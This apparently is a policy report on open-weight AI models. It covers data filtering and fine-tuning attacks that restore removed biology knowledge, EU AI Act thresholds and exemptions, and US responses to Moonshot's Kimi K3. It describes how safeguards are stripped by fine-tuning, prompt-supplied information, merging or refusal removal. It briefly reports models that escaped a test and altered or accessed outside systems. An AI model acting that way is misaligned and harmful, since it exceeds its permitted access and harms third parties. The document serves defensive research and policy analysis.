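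The team designed a filter with two stages. A program searched each training document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 biology documents. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training phase contained too few of these terms to raise concern and passed immediately. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then identify which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

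In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8 per cent in the main phase and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced removals there to 5 per cent.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. It tested them on biology questions that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. To address this, the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that did not show the choices together.

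The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens from the filtered-out subject. They did this over 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either.

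O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. The result is encouraging, but their models were small and much weaker than commercial models of similar size. The filter also removed many harmless documents, and standard tests may miss some of the effects.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Even at $5.45 per chip-hour, the median rental price for the newest chips in November 2026, this comes to about $185, so an attacker could afford to run many more steps.

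Data may be a bigger obstacle. The biology texts came from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But only one group has to do this work if it then shares the modified model. Attackers also have no reason to repair a filtered model while an equally capable unfiltered one is available, so filtering, like the threshold, works much better if all the leading developers adopt it.

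The filtering also failed as a safeguard when the researchers supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A model with a search tool might find such a text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model may add little. How much it adds depends on whether the person would know what to search for and understand the results.

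A second safeguard, circuit breaking, partly filled this gap. It trains a model to scramble its own internal calculations when dangerous subjects come up, and it made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied texts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

OpenAI had less success with filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. Halving the datasets was probably too mild. If a fact appears in 20 documents, a model that sees ten of them can still learn it.

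### Whether filtering could work for hacking

Filtering training data is much less promising for cybersecurity than for biology, because a model can't repair a security flaw without understanding how the flaw works. Removing knowledge of how to handle a biological virus, by contrast, still leaves a model able to write good software.

The gpt-oss study provides some indirect evidence on whether removing texts about hacking from the training data would make a model worse at hacking. Training on hacking puzzles barely helped, and most failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. If general abilities limit a model's hacking, removing those texts may not weaken it much. A developer would instead have to hold back progress in programming and long tasks, the abilities customers most want.

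In this field, users can also easily supply information in the prompt. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from public security fixes that revealed where the flaws were. A filter might still remove rare techniques known only to specialists, but *Open Technical Problems* lists how to separate offensive hacking from defensive work as an open question.

### Later results and unsolved problems

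The results for specialised biology models are less encouraging than those in *Deep Ignorance*. These models learn from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and developers usually publish their weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) finds that attackers may be able to use fine-tuning to recover abilities that data filtering was meant to remove. In one model, Evo 2, a simple statistical tool could extract some of the relevant information even without fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) similarly finds that filtering protein models' training data reduced the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that the reduction did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

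*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes leaving most of a model's weights open to change while protecting a small safety-critical part, for example by encrypting it. The proposal assumes that attackers will not delete, replace or retrain the protected part, because doing so would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That cost may deter casual users, but it is less likely to deter the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study.

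*Open Technical Problems* sets out 16 problems of this kind. One is that researchers have no standard set of attacks for testing a model. Most studies use fine-tuning, but people can also weaken safeguards by merging models, deleting some of the weights or rounding them to fewer bits. A safeguard that resists one method may fail against another, and testing every combination would cost too much. Hosting sites would also have to check thousands of modified models.

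Researchers would like to trace modified models to their originals after release, but current methods would need millions of comparisons to cover a site like Hugging Face, and they work poorly on merged and distilled models. Developers might also prove cryptographically that they left certain data out of training, but this still requires far too much computation for large models.

Developers have little commercial reason to solve these problems, because customers rarely pay for resistance to tampering. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that OpenAI released gpt-oss without any tamper-resistant safeguards, and users have since made hundreds of versions that do not refuse harmful requests. OpenAI had expected this, and based its decision to release the model on how little such versions could do.

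### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can delay publishing its weights, since publication is irreversible. It might first offer the model through a monitored API, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own computers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Thinking Machines Lab recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage and giving defenders early access. It says the stages must be short enough for the lessons to remain relevant.

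An early stage of release can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and people discovered that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the previous version for everyone because it had not published the weights.

A developer can create an intermediate stage by publishing most of a model and keeping the rest on its own computers, so that nobody can run the model without the developer's cooperation. This makes the model slower, because the two parts have to exchange data for every token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. *Open Technical Problems* also considers encrypted models that work only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Current encryption methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, but the larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand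 times as many.

Developers can already delay publishing weights, as Z.ai and Moonshot did with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The length of the delay matters less than whether the developer is looking for problems and is prepared to cancel the release. It would help if developers announced beforehand which findings would make them keep the weights private, since a company that has promised a release date will be reluctant to cancel.

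Releasing a model in stages delays the benefits of open weights, especially for people who need to run the model offline. It also cannot replace worst-case testing, because someone who plans to fine-tune the weights for an attack has no reason to try it on the developer's computers first and can wait until the weights are published.

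## The EU AI Act: an exemption for open models that ends at systemic risk

OpenAI tested gpt-oss under its own voluntary policy. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Developers of less capable open models have fewer duties than developers of similar closed models. The threshold for the most capable models is normally 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and some of the best-known open-weight models fall below it.

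The duties fall on a model's provider, the company or person that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. A Chinese or American company that uploads weights to a public site in the course of its business is a provider even if it charges nothing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

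### Which duties the exemption removes

A provider of a general-purpose model normally has five main duties. Releasing the model as free and open source removes three of them, unless the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Does it apply to an exempt open model? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training and testing for regulators | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
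| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

The Commission reasons that an open release makes the model fairly transparent but may reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The copyright policy must cover how the developer identifies and respects rights holders' objections to having their work mined.

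Removing the need for an EU representative saves a small foreign developer some money, but it leaves the regulator without a contact in the EU if the model later causes problems.

### Conditions on licences and charging money

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The training data and code can stay private, so the Commission's definition of "free and open-source" is much closer to "open-weight" than to the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Commission also accepts proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, but the Initiative's definition would not allow such bans.

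The Commission is strict about commercial terms. A licence does not qualify for the exemption if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires large users to get separate permission. The developer cannot charge for the model, offer it only on a website that carries advertisements, or collect users' personal data for anything except security, but it can sell optional support or a premium version.

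Alibaba could therefore keep the exemption while renting out Qwen on its own cloud, provided the weights remain free elsewhere. If it charges the heaviest users of future open models, as it plans to, those models would lose the exemption, because the Commission counts payment for use above a certain scale as monetisation. Alibaba would then have to write the documentation and appoint a representative, a modest burden for a company of its size.

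### What counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, on the assumption that its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the notification may be due before training starts. The provider of a model with systemic risk has all five ordinary duties and must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

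A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing power used to train it. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's case.

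The total includes the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, even data the developer later discards. A developer that merges several models must add up the computing that went into all of them. But a developer that distils a smaller model from a larger one does not have to count the larger model's training. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a large model's ability to a model that remains below the threshold.

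| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Presumed to pose systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | About 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | No |

The Qwen figure comes from a common approximation of six operations per active weight per training token, or 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion. Turning V3 into R1 added only about 5 per cent to the chip-hours, so R1 was almost certainly below the threshold too. The presumption therefore did not apply to R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1, but did apply to an older and weaker Llama model. Meta has until August 2027 to bring that Llama model into compliance because it released the model before the duties began.

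### How cheaper training erodes the threshold

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would then take, after t years:

compute = 10²⁵ ÷ 3ᵗ

After two years this is 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. After a little over four years it reaches 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. Estimates of the yearly improvement vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a factor of two to six, which would put the two-year figure between 2.8 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

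Meanwhile, companies that spend the savings on larger training runs push more models over the threshold, including some that are far from the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The threshold therefore captures some models unnecessarily and misses efficient ones. Providers have an obvious reason to contest an unnecessary classification but no reason to volunteer an efficient model for extra duties.

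Updating the number would not fully solve this, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The Commission says it has no fixed level of ability in mind. In 2028, a model as capable as today's best might no longer count as advanced, though it would be just as useful to a criminal. No longer treating it as a systemic risk would be reasonable if defences had improved by then, but the definition does not require anyone to check, so the accepted risk could rise gradually.

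### Designation and proposals for a better test

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of registered users. People who download weights do not register with the developer, so the user count will understate an open model's reach.

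Timing is a bigger problem, because the extra duties for a model below the threshold begin when the Commission informs the provider that it has designated the model. If the provider has already published the weights, designation can affect later versions but cannot undo the release. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider six months after the designation.

The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way to rebut the presumption. An internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU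 Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, recommends adjusting for what a model can do and controlling specific dangerous abilities instead of whole models. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas abilities can only be tested once the model exists. A regulator could use both, treating compute as an early warning and basing the final decision on tests of dangerous abilities before release. Raising the threshold alone would ease the burden on some companies but would let even more capable open models keep the exemption.

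### Which duties become hard after publication

A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Before a release, the provider must define measurable levels of risk, test the model, allow a safety margin and send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report justifying its decision. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

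The developer must also ensure that its safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how it distributes the model. A developer that releases open weights will therefore find it hard to avoid something like OpenAI's worst-case testing. Samwald and colleagues suggest keeping the weights private at first as one safeguard.

Several of the developer's continuing duties depend on control that it gives up when it publishes the weights. The developer must keep its safeguards adequate, and may have to withdraw or recall the model if the risk becomes unacceptable. It must also keep monitoring the model's effects, which it can still do by searching public forums, code repositories and known malware. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it must report serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.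 However, it may never learn that an attacker used its model.

Samwald and colleagues recognise one of these limits, noting that the duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. Giving outside evaluators access also becomes easier, since a public download counts as access, although they should also receive the version with the fewest safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code compensates for weak monitoring by emphasising safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model.

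### "Similarly safe" models

The Code contains a form of marginal test. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. Similar benchmark scores are part of the evidence. The developer may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety work, but it must still judge the risk acceptable and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified.

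This is safer than comparing a model with whatever is already available to download. In the earlier example of four developers, the careless one's untested model would not normally qualify for comparison under the Code. Risk could still rise gradually if regulators accepted small increases and let each approved model become the standard for the next. A closed model would also be a poor comparison for an open one with the same scores, because the open model's release is permanent.

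Samwald and colleagues use a looser comparison for security. Under the Code, a developer need not protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. This is reasonable as far as theft is concerned, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But a single release by a company outside the Code can therefore lower the security required of everyone else.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

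The Commission treats a person or company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. If the original provider has not disclosed the original compute and the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

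DeepSeek trained V3 for 2.788 million chip-hours, so the one-third limit would be about 929,000 chip-hours. Turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, which buys about 147,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. An outside company that had done the same work would therefore have fallen far short of the limit, although it would have greatly improved the model's reasoning. Removing a model's refusals takes much less computing than that. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach a third, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

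A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

The rule protects thousands of small businesses from paperwork. It is a weak control on misuse, because the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat removing a model's refusals as a significant change in risk. But hobbyists who share such modified models for free may not be acting commercially, in which case the Act's duties for providers would not apply to them.

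### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe.

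The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), they went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Huxiu adds that the Commission did not publish the full list, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai received one.

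The best-known follow-up concerns closed models. The AI Office asked OpenAI about the intrusion at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes models used for research before they are put on the market, so it may not cover incidents during internal testing.

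The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three civil society groups have urged the EU in an open letter to verify providers' claims about compute and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Open weights make verification only partly easier, because an inspector can count a model's weights but needs the developer's records to know how many tokens it trained on and how much private data it generated.

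The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed other parts of the Act by banning sexual deepfake systems and delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, in fields such as employment, until December 2027 or August 2028. Once those rules apply, a company that builds a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the supplier of any AI model inside it. The exemption for free open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a company that has simply downloaded Qwen may struggle to get one.

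### How foreign developers have responded

Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, according to PPC Land. OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral signed, but the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow the Code must show by other means how it meets its duties. The Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and access.

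Some developers have used licences to keep their models out of Europe. Meta withholds rights to its multimodal Llama 4 models from companies based in the EU, and Tencent's licence for several Hunyuan models excludes the EU altogether. If a European company builds such a model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company then takes on a provider's duties, even though it did not train the model and may know little about its data.

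Huxiu reports that about 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, but that Chinese developers had not signed this one either. European companies have continued to adopt Chinese models, and Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software. Developers can evidently gain European customers without joining the EU's voluntary schemes, although the Act still applies to them.

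### Objections from open-source groups and safety researchers

While legislators were negotiating the Act in 2023, a coalition including Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI asked for proportionate rules and for assurance that sharing components in a public repository would not by itself create heavy duties. The exemption grants part of this request. The Commission has also clarified that a model's provider is whoever develops and uploads it, not the site that hosts it.

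De Gregorio argues that duties to monitor and control a model still favour closed developers, because they assume access that open-weight developers give up on release. This describes the burden fairly, though the Code allows developers to use public sources for monitoring. The burden also falls on few projects, because a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $16 million at V3's cost per operation, more than most volunteers and universities can afford.

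De Gregorio also complained that "free and open-source" was ambiguous. A strict reading would have excluded most open-weight models from the exemption, while a loose one might have left dangerous models without scrutiny. The Commission largely adopted the loose reading in its guidelines two months later.

Özcan and colleagues warn against a two-tier system in which regulators scrutinise closed models rigorously but give similarly capable open ones little oversight. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply equally to both, but this gap can still arise when an efficient open model is trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to publish a summary of its training data, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require it to test whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

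*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same researchers, calls for shared standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Applying the full systemic-risk rules to every model above 10²³ FLOP would needlessly burden many developers whose models pose little danger. A narrower duty to test for a few abilities that could cause severe harm would burden developers less, and it would reveal those abilities in efficient models while developers could still decide not to release the weights.

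## Kimi K3: how the United States and China responded to a near-frontier open model

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. The EU already had rules for such a release, but neither the United States nor China had a law specifically for published weights. Both governments were already discussing controls, and K3 became a specific case in those debates.

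### A strong model and an accusation of theft

Uren reports that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, second on an index from the testing company Vals AI, and first on a leaderboard for programming website interfaces. Moonshot said that the model still trailed the strongest closed models, and British and American government tests found it well behind them in cybersecurity. K3 cost far less than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot also wanted a share of the revenue from companies that hosted K3.

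A week after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Officials alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Moonshot denied distilling any other model.

The dates make the allegation about Fable 5 doubtful. Anthropic released the model in June, after a presidential order of 2 June on testing, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the model off for everyone because it could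 not check every user's nationality. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had at most about 25 days of public access in which to collect answers and train on them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

The broader charge is harder to dismiss. Federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. But distillation could have helped Moonshot without explaining most of K3's ability. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has no commercial reason to flatter a rival, doubts that distillation accounts for the model's performance. Lambert also thinks people overstate its importance, although his publication,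 Interconnects AI, signed a letter supporting open weights.

Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide better evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) says the company reported in October that these defences had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. If Chinese developers depended heavily on this material, their models should now fall further behind. But new limits on their access to chips could have the same effect, which will make the cause difficult to identify.

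How Moonshot trained K3 matters little for the marginal test, because a criminal gains the same help from a distilled model as from an independently developed one with the same abilities and safeguards. The accusation of distillation may justify compensation or sanctions, but it is not evidence that publishing the weights was dangerous.

### American policy before K3

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, considered marginal risks and benefits, as the OECD did a year later. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones. It recommended collecting evidence, developing thresholds for action and keeping the ability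 to intervene.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country but exempted published weights. A licence makes little sense for a file that anyone can download, but the exemption meant that a developer needed permission to send weights to one foreign customer and not to publish them for the whole world. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

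The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. It left the decision to publish with developers and called for leading open models "founded on American values". This was partly because such models could become standards around the world, and K3 gave China the same opportunity to set a standard.

### The campaign for and against a ban

Some officials wanted to keep Chinese models out of the American market. According to Just Security, one idea was to declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block commercial dealings with foreigners. Another was to apply export controls to models that Americans obtain from abroad, which would use a law about exports to restrict imports. Senator Josh Hawley had earlier proposed a ban.

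The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote on 22 July that a ban would raise American startups' costs while their foreign competitors kept access to the models. Two days later, a group including Microsoft and Nvidia published a more general defence of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which by August had more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The signatories acknowledged that nobody can withdraw published weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and to punish only unlawful extraction.

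The letter has broad support, but many signatories would lose money under a ban because they sell chips, rent out computers or build products on open models. The letter also never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still accept restrictions on Chinese models.

Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights, but wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Just Security objects that punishing Chinese developers for unproven distillation would remove Anthropic's main open competitors. Anthropic does have this commercial interest, but the tests it proposes could apply equally to its own models.

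### Blacklists, government purchases and American alternatives

Bessent's threat included the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

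Listing a company can slow its future work by making chips harder to buy, but does not by itself stop Americans from downloading models it has already published. Z.ai was on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July intrusion.

The government has more control over what it buys. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, urged the Commerce Secretary in July to extend the Defense Department's ban on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to all federal contractors. One of his examples was Cursor, a programming tool that defence contractors use to write software and whose coding agent is based on a Kimi model. He also cited an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build on Chinese models. In a survey in Y Combinator's letter, nearly half of founders reported using open-weight models from any country, so that estimate looks too high.

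In October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would prevent federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to exclude models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, as well as models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Thomson Reuters' Thomson-1, an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, would probably fall under such a rule. So might the Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers, although Meta made the original.

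The House committees' November report recommends a similar mix of measures, including building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are in use and punishing illicit extraction. The committees compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost Congress $5 billion to replace. The comparison is a useful warning about dependence. But a company that owns a copy of K3 can keep running it if China stops supplying new versions, and can often switch to another model by changing only its software.

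Support for American open models had the fewest opponents. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of open models, to be paid only once they deliver a model that meets set standards of performance and safety. It also suggests that closed developers sell American companies the right to distil their models. Some developers already have private funding. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. The promised payments could help safety if the standards included worst-case testing, but rewarding performance alone would pay developers to publish stronger models without making them any safer.

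### Testing as a condition of market access

Just Security recommends testing all highly capable models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing them on the American market only if they pass. China already requires developers to submit models for a content review before offering them to the Chinese public. CAISI's tests of K3 suggest that American officials could assess Chinese models too, particularly when the developer offers a model as a service before publishing the weights.

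The federal government began its own reviews in June, when President Trump asked American developers to submit models for a voluntary 30-day testing period before release. In August the programme apparently excluded open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He points out that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems, yet the next version would have escaped review because Meta planned to publish its weights.

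Testing an open model is useful if testers first remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because the test then measures the capabilities criminals could get by downloading the model. This answers the common objection that testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy responds to the objection by noting that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, but this is a weak answer because a closed developer can detect some of these attempts and respond.

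Three proposals in Congress would give the government firmer powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations of advanced models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

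All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, so Congress could still change how they apply to open weights. Blocking an open-weight model would be especially valuable before its weights are published and almost useless afterwards. Prior approval under MONITOR therefore suits open weights better than a system that relies on correcting problems later.

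SAFE AI's liability rule would be harder to apply. If a stranger fine-tunes an open-weight model and the new version attacks a company, a court would have to decide whether the original developer caused the harm. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. By then, open-weight models would have passed today's best closed ones if they kept improving at their recent pace.

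These powers would work best against American developers such as Meta. The US government could not place evaluators inside Moonshot's offices in Beijing, but it could prohibit American companies from hosting or selling a model that had not passed the tests.

By early December the United States had adopted much less than officials had discussed in July:

| Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
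| General ban on Chinese open-weight models | None by mid-October |
| Entity List additions over distillation | None by mid-October |
| Defense Department ban on DeepSeek | In force |
| Wider bans on government purchases | Before Congress in October |
| Limits on Chinese developers' use of chips abroad | New rule in November |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Not law on 4 December |

The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

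### Whether a ban could work

A ban could not recover copies that people already have. Someone with a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download K3, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in about 31 hours. The journalist Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because criminals abroad would still download the weights.

MacCarthy disagrees, arguing that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which must all obey American law. If these companies had to remove a model, fewer people would use it. This argument is stronger for K3 than for a small model, because few people own enough chips to run K3 privately. But a foreign criminal could rent chips or API access from a company outside the United States, and anyone could use a smaller model distilled from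 K3. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosting is the main weakness and looks to international cooperation to solve it.

The value of a ban therefore depends on its purpose. A ban would mainly affect companies that obey it, so it would do little to prevent cyberattacks but could keep American businesses from depending on Chinese suppliers. Those businesses would lose cheap models and have fewer suppliers to choose from.

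Banning derivatives would be harder than banning K3 itself. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a version hosted in Europe. He is also a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but the problem is real because current methods cannot reliably trace distilled or merged models to their originals. A government buyer can require a supplier to disclose which models it used, but a general ban would require investigators to find undisclosed use.

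Free speech law is another obstacle to a ban. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to express ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, since nobody writes them by hand and people can learn little by reading them. Still, an American researcher who shares or studies a model could argue that a ban restricts the exchange of scientific information.

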